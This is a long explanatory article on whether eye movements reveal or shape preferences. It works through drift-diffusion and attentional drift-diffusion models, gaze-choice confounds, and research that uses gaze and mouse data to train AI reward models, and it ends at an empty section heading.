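# Does where people look reveal what they want, or shape it?

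## Gaze, choice and preference, and four ways they can be linked

People tend to choose what they look at longer. Psychologists have found this pattern with foods, faces and gambles, and *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review of the field, treats it as well established. An AI system might therefore use eye movements to infer what its user wants without asking questions. But researchers disagree about why looking and choosing are associated, and what anyone can infer from a look depends on the reason.

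A shopper wearing smart glasses stands at a shelf with a chocolate bar on the left and a bag of nuts on the right. The glasses have a camera facing the shelf and sensors facing the eyes. The shopper looks at the chocolate for half a second, the nuts for one second, and the chocolate again for another second. An AI assistant in the glasses adds up the times, concludes that the shopper wants the chocolate, and saves this for the next shopping list. The assistant may be right, but the shopper may also have looked at the chocolate because it was on the left or had a brighter wrapper, or after choosing it for a reason unrelated to liking it.

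### What an eye tracker measures

A fixation is a short period when the eyes rest on one spot. Dwell time is the total time a person looks at an option during a decision, which can include several fixations. Here it is 1.5 seconds for the chocolate and 1.0 for the nuts. Gaze share is the fraction of total looking time spent on one option, so the chocolate's share is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

Researchers do not agree on these definitions. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018), in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found that they defined a fixation in many different ways. One cause of confusion, which matters a good deal for eye-tracking glasses, is that trackers measure gaze relative to different things. A tracker fixed to a computer screen gives the point on the screen where someone is looking, while a head-mounted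 tracker gives a point in the video from a camera that moves with the head. If the shopper keeps staring at the chocolate while turning to let someone pass, that point moves across the video frame, and software written for a desktop tracker may count a new eye movement.

The glasses also need a program to identify what the wearer is looking at. In *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation* (2025), Knopp, Auras and colleagues analysed recordings from nine people who wore eye-tracking glasses while judging which of two animated walkers moved more naturally. The team had to train a neural network to find the walkers in the video before they could interpret the gaze data.

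Gaze share is a little more robust than dwell time. According to *Optimizing Fixation Filters for Eye-Tracking on Small Screens*, dwell times from raw gaze samples are about 20% longer than summed fixations, because raw samples include jumps and jitter. If the dwell times for both snacks increase by 20%, the chocolate's share is still 60%.

Eye trackers don't measure attention directly, because people can attend to something at the edge of vision without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. In *Covert attention is flexibly allocated in value-guided choice* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2025), 31 people chose between patches of coloured dots. A patch was more valuable if a larger proportion of its dots were in a target colour. Shortly after a participant's eyes landed on a patch, letters flashed for 150 milliseconds at that patch, at the rival patch and at an empty one.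 Participants reported the rival's letter more accurately than the empty patch's, and that accuracy rose with the rival's relative value. When they reported the rival's letter correctly, they were also less biased towards the patch they had looked at last.

Perkovic, Schoemann and colleagues (2023), in *Covert attention leads to fast and accurate decision-making*, reanalysed five published studies and found that people evaluated options without looking directly at them, even when not instructed to. So a shopper may give the nuts a good deal of consideration that the eye-tracking glasses don't record.

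### Value, choice and preference

The assistant concluded that the shopper "wants" the chocolate, but "wants" is ambiguous. It could refer to subjective value, which is how much a person wants an option. Experimenters usually measure this before participants make any choices. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) reanalysed snack experiments in which hungry participants first saw foods one at a time. In most of the studies, they rated how much they would like to eat each food. In the others, they stated the most they would pay for it, in an auction whose rules make an honest answer the best strategy. After that, they saw the foods in pairs and picked one to eat at the end.

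A choice is a single act. It mostly follows value, though participants in these experiments sometimes picked the food they had rated lower. A shopper who loves chocolate may also buy nuts instead because a friend at home cannot have milk. *The Tell-Tale Look* notes that what people like and what they plan to choose often differ in purchases, where practical considerations also matter.

A preference is a person's comparison between options, such as liking chocolate better than nuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces a long dispute over how preferences relate to choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, with no mention of the mind. The opposing view is that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a choice is only evidence of a preference. The encyclopedia gives the example of a dinner guest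 who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl. She would have taken it if there had been an orange as well, so it would be a mistake to infer her taste in fruit from her leaving the apple.

To write next week's shopping list, the assistant needs to know what the shopper prefers across occasions. Today's choice is weaker evidence of that than of what the shopper wants today, and today's gaze is even weaker evidence if it only predicts today's choice.

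### How a choice builds up over time

Explanations of the association between gaze and choice differ over the order of events while a person is choosing. The usual account of choosing is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for two options builds up until it reaches a bound that settles the choice. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) explains the model without much mathematics.

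Picture a running score that starts at zero and moves up with evidence for the chocolate and down with evidence for the nuts. In food choice the evidence comes from internal sources, as *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* puts it; a remembered taste would be one. Over a small step of time Δt:

change in score = k × (value of chocolate − value of nuts) × Δt + noise

The first part is the drift, which is the average direction and speed of the score, and k sets how strongly value drives it. The noise represents moment-to-moment changes in the shopper's evaluation. The shopper chooses the chocolate if the score reaches +B and the nuts if it reaches −B. A higher B makes the shopper slower and more careful. When the snacks are close in value, the drift is weak, so the score takes longer to reach a bound and noise may push it to either one. This fits the finding that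 choices between similarly valued options are slower and harder to predict from ratings. Lee and Pezzulo (2026) list this pattern among the robust ones in the field in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*.

In the model, the probability of choosing the chocolate is 1 / (1 + e^(−cD)), where D is the difference in value and c is larger when the bound is higher and smaller when there is more noise. This probability is 50% when cD = 0 and 73% when cD = 1.

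Response time, the interval between seeing the snacks and pressing a key or reaching out, is longer than the decision. It also includes taking in the scene and carrying out the movement, which Myers and colleagues say together take 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in typical tasks. So the shopper has already chosen a moment before the hand moves.

### Four causal links behind one correlation

The assistant assumes that value draws gaze, so the shopper's eyes go to the chocolate because the shopper wants it. For this to explain the first look, the shopper must be able to judge the snacks from the corner of the eye. Monkeys can judge options this way. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, two monkeys chose between options that each had two attributes. When one option was better on both, the monkeys looked at it first on 76.5% and 68.5%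 of trials, respectively.

Gaze may also influence choice. If evidence for the chocolate counts for more while the shopper is looking at it, a longer look makes the shopper more likely to choose it, whatever caused the look. The attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM) includes this effect by giving less weight to the option the shopper isn't looking at.

Alternatively, people may look at an option because they have already chosen it. Once the score has reached the bound, they look at the winning option, usually before their hand reaches it. Zylberberg and colleagues built a model of this post-decision gaze in which looking has no effect on the decision. They fitted it only to choices and response times, but it still reproduced people's tendency to choose the snack they looked at last.

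Finally, an outside factor such as position, brightness or novelty may draw gaze. In the snack data that Zylberberg and colleagues used for their simulations, the first look went to the left item 74% of the time. Cavanagh, Malalasekera and colleagues (2019), in *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, found that monkeys looked quickly at new items but did not prefer to choose them.

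As the novelty result suggests, an outside factor that draws gaze makes looking and choosing go together only if it also affects the choice. How much an item stands out can do this. Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues, in *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, found that when people chose food very quickly, it influenced their choices more than their preferences did. That influence could work through gaze, but it doesn't have to. *The Interplay of Top-down, Bottom-up, and Covert Attention Processes in Consumer Choice* describes highly motivated consumers who were more likely to make a choice when conspicuous labels matched their goals, without looking directly. A factor that affects both gaze and choice, and so makes the link between them misleading about cause, is called a confounder.

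The correlation between gaze and choice is, on its own, weak evidence about its cause. Suppose that over many trips the shopper takes the snack they looked at longer 70% of the time.

- If value draws gaze, the snack the shopper values more might get the longer look on 75% of trips and, independently, end up in the basket on 90%. Looking and choosing then agree on 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of trips.
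- If an outside factor is responsible, put "the snack on the left" in place of "the snack the shopper values more". It catches the eye and is nearest the hand, and the arithmetic is identical.
- If gaze influences choice, the shopper might like both snacks equally and look at them at random, with the longer look winning 70% of the time.
- If a choice already made draws gaze, looking and choosing would agree on 50% of trips by chance, and a late look at the snack already chosen could bring another 20% into line.

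The assistant records 70% in every case. What counts as a confounder also depends on who is asking. A psychologist who wants to know whether gaze influences choice has to account for value, because value can drive both. The assistant is trying to infer value, so it has to account for how the shelf is arranged instead.

### Interventions that separate the links

Recording more trips in the same way would make the 70% more precise but wouldn't show what causes it. To tell the links apart, an experimenter has to change one thing and hold the others constant.

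| Link | What to change | What happens if the link is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Value draws gaze | Make one snack less appealing, for example by serving plenty of it beforehand, and record looks before any choice is due | Early looks shift away from that snack |
| Gaze influences choice | Set viewing times at random | The snack on view for longer wins more often |
| A choice already made draws gaze | Ask which snack to discard instead of which to keep | Late looks go to the snack the shopper discards |
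| An outside factor draws gaze | Swap sides or wrappers at random | Looks follow the side or the wrapper, whichever snack is there |

The discard question separates value from choice, because people normally choose the snack they value more but discard the one they value less. Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues (2014), in *Two systems drive attention to rewards*, asked people to pick either the item to keep or the item to discard, and found that gaze moved towards whichever item they ended up selecting. So value cannot be the only thing that draws people's eyes. The result does not show whether their eyes moved before or after they decided.

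Manipulating gaze is harder, since people look where they like. One workaround is the gaze-contingent prompt, a request to choose immediately, triggered by where the person has been looking. *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* (Le Pelley and Newell, 2026) reports two experiments with 217 people in which these prompts changed how much risk people accepted. This is evidence that the timing of a look can affect a choice.

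Swapping the display at random is the easiest of the four. Knopp and colleagues, for example, randomized the walkers' direction on each trial, and they suspect that it largely determined where people looked first. The first look helped predict the decision for only two of the nine participants, while the last look was the best predictor for all nine.

A single decision can involve more than one link. *Bidirectional links between covert attention and value-guided choice* reports that an option's value draws covert attention and that covert attention changes value and choice.

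### Learning preferences from behaviour in AI

Much of current AI training relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. Its main tool is the reward model, which learns to predict which outputs people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) matches how often people prefer answer A to answer B. Developers then use the reward model to train a language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The formula has the same form as the choice probability in the drift-diffusion model, but it uses scores instead of values and leaves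 out the time course.

Critics doubt that we can rely this heavily on choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that such training substitutes preferences for values and treats them as uniform and fixed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people depart from their preferences systematically, and that a formula allowing only for random noise will misinterpret these departures. Behaviour alone does not reveal these biases, because the same choices could in principle come from a person who pursues their preferences or from one who consistently acts against them.

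An assistant trained on which option people looked at longer, instead of which they marked as better, has these problems as well as the ambiguity of gaze. Its reward model would learn to give high scores to whatever attracts the eyes. If people look longer at the left side of the shelf, it would score the chocolate higher because it is there.

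## How AI systems infer preferences from gaze

AI systems use gaze to infer what a person is referring to, whether the person is struggling or disagrees, and what the person prefers. Each inference needs a different assumption about why people look where they do. If a shopper looks at a chocolate bar and asks an AI assistant "Does this contain milk?", the assistant can work out what "this" means by assuming only that people look at what they are talking about. To conclude that the shopper wants the chocolate, it has to assume that where people look depends on what they value, which is much harder to establish.

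### What a person is referring to

Consumer glasses are starting to use gaze to work out what the wearer is referring to. According to GeekRadar's *Xiaomi AI Glasses Pro pair 4K recording with an assistant that follows* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi planned to unveil glasses on 10 December 2026 that can use the wearer's gaze direction to help an assistant answer questions. It was not yet clear how the glasses would handle gaze data.

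*From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research prototypes that combine gaze with speech and pointing to work out which object a person means. Mistakes about which object someone means are easy to catch. If a shopper asks about one snack and the assistant answers about another, the shopper will notice and ask again. But if the assistant silently adds the wrong snack to a list of the shopper's preferences, the shopper won't know to correct it.

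*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the hardware, covers prototypes that track the eyes with near-infrared cameras or with small radar modules near the eye. It also covers a system that detects when the wearer is reading, so the glasses can run text recognition only then. According to the survey, this system measures reading activity, not comprehension.

### Whether a person is struggling or disagrees

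Danry and colleagues also tried to infer comprehension from gaze. Thirty-six people read short passages while wearing Meta's Aria research glasses. Every half second, the system sent the language model GPT-4.1 the view from the glasses, with a red dot where the wearer was looking, and the model named the word or object there. After each passage, GPT-4.1 searched the list of these words and objects for signs of difficulty, and a voice assistant used this analysis to offer help. The baseline was the same assistant with an analysis of the text alone.

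People who had talked to the gaze-aware assistant answered 96.3% of recall questions correctly, compared with 88.9% for the baseline. Each passage had three recall questions, so the difference is about one more correct answer per passage for every four or five people. Scores on definitions and underlying concepts did not differ significantly.

The system treats lingering and rereading as signs of difficulty. Several participants said this was wrong in their case. One complained that it mistook rereading for struggling, when "those were the parts I understood the best", and another had skimmed a part because the topic was familiar. Danry and colleagues suspect they made this worse by prompting the model to look for problems.

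Disagreement is harder to detect. For *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?* (2026), Mohamed Selim, Bhatti and colleagues showed 30 people 154 captioned photographs and told them that a machine learning model had written the captions. Half of the captions contained one wrong word. Participants marked whether they agreed with each caption while an eye tracker and a camera recorded their eyes and faces. The team then tried to predict the answers from the recordings, assuming that people show disagreement with an AI in some of the ways they show it to each other, such as looking away.

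They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on agreements and on disagreements, where chance is 50%. Models trained on some participants and tested on others reached 57.0%. Models for individual participants reached 68.4%, but that average uses whichever of nine combinations of gaze features and time window worked best for each person. Picking the best of nine after seeing the results lets luck raise the average, and no single combination averaged more than 63.1%. Predictions from facial expressions were no better than chance.

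Advice from an AI can also change what the same eye movements mean. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 54 people read claims and evidence and judged whether each claim was true, with no AI advice, correct advice or incorrect advice. They made fewer fixations on the evidence with correct advice than with none, and looked at it more with incorrect advice than with correct advice. The team used gaze and pupil size to predict mental effort, confidence and accuracy, and found that the relationships differed between the three conditions. A program trained to infer confidence from eye data on people working alone may therefore misjudge it when people receive AI advice.

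Sun and colleagues report that gaze was best at predicting whether a judgement was right, with an accuracy of about 79%. However, participants were right about 79% of the time, so a program that always predicted "right" would have done equally well. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.62 on a measure of how well they ranked right judgements above wrong ones, where chance is 0.5.

A long look doesn't always mean approval. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation and found that unsafe AI recommendations attracted significantly more attention than safe ones. A reward model that used dwell time as a sign of preference would have given the unsafe recommendations higher scores.

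### Predicting choices between images

To train image generators, developers show people two images and ask which is better. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tested whether gaze predicts the answer. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, each pair with its prompt, and made 1,800 choices in total. They took as long as they liked, about 11 seconds on average, then pressed a key for the left or right image and rated their confidence. The team randomized which image appeared on the left, so guessing would be right half the time. They trained a simple statistical model on gaze data from some participants and tested it on others.

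The paper's main accuracy figure is 68%, which the team got after removing the most useful signal, the location of the last fixation. That location alone gave 76% accuracy, while all the gaze features together gave 75.1%, so the other features added nothing. The location of the first fixation predicted nothing.

The remaining features, such as dwell time and the number of fixations on each image, are totals for the whole trial, so they still include the last second. Participants looked about equally at the images until roughly a second before the key press. The share of their gaze on the image they were about to choose then rose, reaching about 80% by the time they pressed the key. Psychologists call this late shift the gaze cascade.

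By a rough calculation, the last second could account for the whole difference in dwell time, which was only 0.17 seconds (2.30 seconds for the chosen image against 2.13 for the other). If the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80% over that second, it averages 65%, so the chosen image gets up to 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 seconds more than the other. Participants also went back to the chosen image more often (3.3 times against 2.9), but that count includes the final visit.

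Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 68% as a sign that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial. Their graph of gaze over time makes this doubtful, since the curve stays near 50% until the end. Testing this would require cutting the last second from every recording and retraining the model.

The team writes that training reward models purely on gaze, rather than on people's answers, "may be premature", because the accuracy is modest and the cascade comes only a second before the key press, which gives the answer anyway. They think gaze is more promising for judging how confident people are. Participants switched between the images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The number of switches separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common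 category. A developer could use this to give hesitant answers less weight in training. This use also relies on an assumption that is easier to defend, that people look back and forth when they are unsure, whichever image they end up preferring.

### Mouse and eye movements on chatbot replies

Chatbot users rarely rate the replies they get. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a figure of 1–3%. They built a dataset called IFLLM to test whether reading behaviour could substitute for the missing ratings. It contains 1,336 conversations between chatbots and 59 Mechanical Turk crowd workers. A website logged each worker's mouse position and gaze, estimated from an ordinary webcam, about ten times a second. In about half of the conversations, workers saw replies from two chatbots side by side and marked which they preferred.

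Chang and colleagues assume that people spend more time on a reply they like and read further down it. They trained reward models to predict the preferred reply from its text, either alone or with gaze and mouse data. They then used the predictions for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. They trained eight small language models this way, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 10.

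| Data the reward model used | Accuracy in predicting the preferred reply | Increase in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Text and gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Text and mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Text, gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy rose from 55% to 64% and that the improvement from preference training nearly tripled, but these results come from different reward models. The improvement rose from 0.12 to 0.35 with the reward model that didn't use gaze data. Adding gaze data made the reward model slightly more accurate but cut the improvement almost in half. Chang and colleagues think the model with gaze data had overfitted, meaning it had learned noise in the webcam data.

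The increase in accuracy is also less clear than it looks. The text-only model in the table is a language model, while the others are random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the team gave the same language model the gaze and mouse data, its accuracy rose from 55.5% to only 59.0%. The team also chose the 50 most useful features for the random forests using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. A random forest that used every feature reached 60.7%.

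Mouse movement helped most with long replies, because workers have to scroll to read them. To scroll, they move the mouse over the text box, so its position follows their gaze and shows how far they have read. With short replies, the mouse can be anywhere, and its position was only weakly correlated with gaze. For these replies, the random forest relied more on gaze data. After DPO with the text-and-mouse reward model, scores rose by 0.22 for short replies, 0.39 for medium ones and 0.43 for long ones.

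This data has the same problem as the shopper's shelf, where position affects looking. Workers read the left reply faster than the right one, and they focused on different parts of a reply depending on which side it was on. Some of the features also cover the period when workers were marking their preference, so a model could be picking up signs of a choice they had already made.

### Gaze predicted from text

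Some reward models use predicted eye movements instead of new eye-tracking recordings. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025) presents GazeReward, a method that gives a reward model both the text and estimates of how people would read it, such as how long they would look at each word. The estimates come from models trained on earlier recordings of people's eye movements as they read.

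The baseline was the same reward model without the estimates. On OASST1, a dataset of human-rated chatbot conversations, the best version raised accuracy from 65.5% to 71.5%. On HelpSteer2, another set of rated replies, the best version raised it from 53.3% to 62.4%. The largest gain was on the RewardBench benchmark, where a reward model built on Mistral 7B went from 41.2% to 60.5%. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so part of that gain only brought the model up to chance.

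These results don't show whether a person's gaze reveals what that person prefers, because GazeReward uses gaze estimated from the text alone. Its reward therefore also depends only on the text. If one reader loves an answer and another finds it patronising, an eye tracker might record a difference between them, but GazeReward would use identical gaze data for both.

The improvement may instead come from general knowledge about reading that the eye-movement models contribute, such as which words slow people down. A reward model would struggle to learn this from the roughly 6,000 comparisons in each training set. Using these models could make a small dataset more useful, and it avoids the privacy problems of tracking users. But it gives an assistant no information about what its own user thinks of a reply.

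*AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) used both recorded and predicted gaze. It added a term to DPO that compares a language model's internal representation of a sentence with one derived from readers' eye movements. This made the model better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The method relies on the assumption that eye movements reflect how people process a sentence, which has much better support than the idea that they reflect liking. But grammaticality is a narrow test of preferences, since people can dislike a grammatical answer.

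Other researchers have used predicted gaze in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They divided each answer's score among its words according to how much attention readers would probably give each one. Training converged faster, and the resulting models performed as well or slightly better. This method uses gaze to estimate which words matter, but the preferences still come from people's explicit comparisons.

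### Predicting a choice and measuring a preference

*Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Tsaryk and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for recorded gaze. The team used an older dataset in which people looked at pairs of computer-generated faces and chose the more attractive one. They combined several machine learning models, ranked 144 test trials by the models' predictions and checked the top 70. The predictions were right in 65 of them, compared with about 35 for random guessing.

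One of the five features was how long people looked at each face in the last 200 milliseconds of the trial. Some of those looks probably came after the person had decided. Such looks can still help predict which key the person will press, but they add no information about how much the person likes each face beyond what we can learn from the choice itself.

To show that gaze measures preference, researchers would have to compare it with something other than the choice, such as ratings people gave beforehand. Chang and colleagues came closer to this when they had workers rate the quality of replies shown one at a time, from 1 to 5, and tried to predict the ratings from text, gaze and mouse data. The model explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings, which is much less impressive than the 64% accuracy in predicting choices. Part of the reason may be that workers used the scale differently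 and seldom changed their rating within a session, so the result is weak evidence that the signal is missing.

A signal can even be better at predicting choices and worse at revealing preferences. Take the earlier example of a shopper who puts the snack they prefer in the basket on 90% of trips, and suppose the assistant can use one of two signals:

- The early look depends on preference. As before, it goes to the preferred snack on 75% of trips and matches the choice on 70%.
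- The late look depends only on the choice and matches it on 76% of trips, the accuracy that Papadopoulos and colleagues got from the last fixation. It goes to the preferred snack on 0.76 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.10 = 71% of trips.

A developer who tests both signals against recorded choices will pick the late look, which matches those choices 76% of the time, compared with 70% for the early look. But the early look is better for learning what the shopper prefers, at 75% compared with 71%. What the shopper puts in the basket is a better guide to preference than either look, at 90%, and the camera in the glasses can already record it.

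## Gaze as an influence on choice: the attentional drift-diffusion model

Looking at a snack may make people more likely to choose it, in which case their purchases partly reflect where they happened to look. The attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM) is the standard mathematical version of this idea. We can use it to calculate how much someone has to look at the less valued of two snacks before they are more likely to choose it than the other.

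### The snack experiment

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, asked 39 Caltech students to go without food for three hours. The students then rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and made 100 choices between pairs of them, taking as long as they liked, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The team left out snacks with negative ratings and kept the two ratings in each pair within five points of each other, so that few choices were obvious. At the end, each student ate the snack they had chosen on one randomly selected trial.

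The students chose the higher-rated snack only 78% of the time. In the ordinary drift-diffusion model, the other 22% is due to noise, but in the aDDM some of it is due to gaze.

### The model's two equations

The aDDM keeps the running score of the ordinary model, with bounds at +1 for the left snack and −1 for the right one, but it has two rules for updating the score each millisecond. While the person is looking left:

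V(t) = V(t − 1) + d × (r_L − θ × r_R) + ε(t)

While the person is looking right:

V(t) = V(t − 1) + d × (θ × r_L − r_R) + ε(t)

V(t) is the score at millisecond t, and r_L and r_R are the person's ratings of the left and right snacks. The constant d sets how fast the ratings move the score. The noise, ε(t), is a new random number each millisecond, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The attention discount, θ, is the weight given to the snack the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, both equations reduce to the ordinary model and gaze has no effect. If θ is 0, the rating of the snack the person isn't looking at has no effect on the score.

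The model doesn't explain where people look. Krajbich and colleagues based its eye movements on their recordings of students. The simulated gaze started on the left as often as the students' did, then alternated between the snacks, with fixations as long as those the students made when facing similarly difficult choices.

The team fitted the model to the choices and response times on even-numbered trials. The best values were d = 0.0002, σ = 0.02 and θ = 0.3, so a snack counted for 30% of its value while the student was looking at the other one. This fit was slightly but significantly better than the best fits with θ fixed at 0 or 1. Its log-likelihood, which is closer to zero for a better fit, was −3,704, against −3,710 for θ = 0 and −3,708 for θ = 1. In separate fits for each student, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39. So 0.3 is a rough figure for the group, and many students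 probably discounted the snack they weren't looking at less than it implies.

### When a longer look favours the less valued snack

Suppose the shopper values the chocolate on the left at 3 and the nuts on the right at 4. With θ = 0.3, the drift is proportional to:

- 3 − 0.3 × 4 = +1.8 while the shopper looks at the chocolate
- 0.3 × 3 − 4 = −3.1 while the shopper looks at the nuts

The score moves towards whichever snack the shopper is looking at, but faster towards the nuts. To find the gaze share at which these movements cancel out, let g be the chocolate's share. The average drift is zero when

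g × (r_L − θ × r_R) + (1 − g) × (θ × r_L − r_R) = 0

and solving for g gives

g = (r_R − θ × r_L) / ((1 − θ) × (r_L + r_R)) = (4 − 0.9) / (0.7 × 7) = 63%

If the shopper spends more than 63% of the time looking at the chocolate, the average drift favours the chocolate, even though the shopper values the nuts more. With the students' average θ of 0.52, the threshold rises to 73%. If θ is 0.75 or higher, no amount of looking is enough, because the drift favours the chocolate during a look at it only if r_L is greater than θ × r_R.

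Noise makes the choice probabilistic. In one second of looking at the chocolate, the score moves an average of 0.36 towards the chocolate's bound, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If the shopper looks back and forth often enough for the average drift to be a good approximation, the ordinary model's formula gives the probability of choosing the chocolate, with the average drift in place of the difference in value. The fitted values of d and σ happen to make the constant c equal to 1.

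| Chocolate's gaze share | Average drift, in rating points | Chance of choosing the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.14 | 24% |
| 50% | −0.65 | 34% |
| 60% | −0.16 | 46% |
| 63% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | +0.82 | 69% |

The shopper at the start spent 60% of the looking time on the chocolate, and the assistant concluded that the shopper wanted it. By this calculation, someone who prefers the nuts would still take the chocolate on 46% of such trips. In Ohio State News' *What are you looking at?*, Krajbich describes using eye tracking to predict when people will go against their usual preference. An assistant that treats a long look as a sign of preference would instead take the same data as evidence that people prefer whatever they looked at longer.

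### What the model explains

Krajbich and colleagues simulated the fitted model and compared it with the odd-numbered trials, which they had not used for fitting. It reproduced these patterns:

- Choices between similarly rated snacks took longer and involved more fixations.
- The last fixation was shorter than those in the middle of a trial, because reaching a bound cuts it off.
- Students usually chose the snack they looked at last, unless they had rated it much lower than the other. This is the last-fixation bias.
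- The more time students spent on one snack relative to the other, the more likely they were to choose it, even after the team allowed for the difference in ratings.
- The longer the first fixation lasted, the more likely students were to choose the snack they had seen first.
- The longer students had looked at one snack, the longer they needed to look at the other before choosing it, because the score had further to travel back. The evidence for this was weak, with one test significant and another not.
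- Students who more often looked left first also chose the left snack more often, with a correlation of 0.38.

The ordinary model accounts for the first two patterns but not for the links between gaze and choice. A model with θ = 0 gets the last-fixation bias wrong because its score always moves towards the snack in view, however bad that snack is. The aDDM with θ = 0.3 did better overall. Its curves for total looking time and for the first fixation went in the right direction, but statistical tests rejected their exact shapes after the team allowed for ratings.

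The left-side pattern could matter for shops and screens. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right may lead people to look at the top left first, which would help explain why sellers value that position more. But the correlation across students could also have another cause, such as a general leftward bias that affects both where they look and what they choose.

The team checked whether the students simply looked longer at what they liked, since these patterns would then mean little. The first look went to the higher-rated snack about half the time, and fixations in the middle of a trial did not get significantly longer as the rating of the snack in view increased. They were slightly longer when that snack was rated above the other one, but the difficulty of the choice had a larger effect on their length. So the ratings explain little of where these students looked.

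The link between gaze and choice is also stronger in some people than in others. Smith and Krajbich (2018), in *Attention and Choice Across Domains*, had 44 students choose between snacks, gambles over snacks, gambles for money, and ways of splitting money with another participant. In all four tasks, the students tended to choose the option they looked at longer and the one they looked at last. Those with a strong link in one task tended to have a strong link in the others. Students with narrower attention on a separate visual test also tended to show a stronger link between looking time and choice. If this is a stable trait, an assistant would need to estimate it for each user, since the same gaze share would mean different things for different people.

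### Does attention multiply value or add to it?

The aDDM multiplies the value of the snack the person isn't looking at by θ. A rival model instead adds a fixed boost, η, to the drift towards the snack the person is looking at, regardless of its value. The drift is then d × (r_L − r_R) + η while the person looks left and d × (r_L − r_R) − η while the person looks right.

The two models differ most clearly when both snacks have the same value. This is the drift towards the left snack while someone looks at it, with θ = 0.3:

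| Value of both snacks | Multiplicative model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | η |
| 1 | 0.7 × d | η |
| 5 | 3.5 × d | η |
| −5 | −3.5 × d | η |

If attention multiplies value, gaze should have more influence when people like both snacks a lot. Decisions should also be faster, because each look moves the score further, so the score reaches a bound sooner. In the additive model, neither the influence of gaze nor the speed of the decision depends on how much people like the snacks overall.

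In *Gaze Amplifies Value in Decision Making*, Smith and Krajbich (2019) tested these predictions on six data sets of 20 to 45 people each. In every data set, people chose faster when the combined value of the options was higher. In most, the link between gaze and choice was stronger for higher values, though the difference was usually too small to be convincing in any single data set. The evidence that gaze multiplies value was clearer for familiar snacks than for small sets of symbols whose value people had learned during the experiment.

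Overall fit does not settle which model is better. An earlier poster on the same six data sets, Smith and Krajbich's *The Multiplicative Role of Attention on Choice* (2017), compares the fits in two ways. Each model fit better on three data sets by one method, while the multiplicative model fit better on five by the other, mostly by small margins. The researchers therefore turned to specific patterns, such as the effect of overall value on speed.

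Later work has made those patterns less decisive. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* finds no increase in the last-fixation bias with overall value in four snack datasets, and shows that faster choices between well-liked snacks could also come from noise that grows with value. Ting and Gluth (2025) go further, titling their paper *High overall values mitigate gaze-related effects in perceptual and preferential choices*. Melanie Touchard called the evidence from two experiments with learned values mixed in a July 2026 conference talk (abstract in MathPsych's *Computational theories of attention in decision making*). Her best multiplicative model did not predict stronger gaze effects for high-value options, so whether a multiplicative model makes that prediction depends on how the multiplication is combined with the rest of the process.

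How an assistant should correct for gaze depends on whether the effect of gaze on choice is additive or multiplicative. Under the additive model, it could subtract the same amount for a given difference in looking time, regardless of the items' values. But under the multiplicative model, the correction would depend on those values, which the assistant is trying to find out.

### Choices between losses

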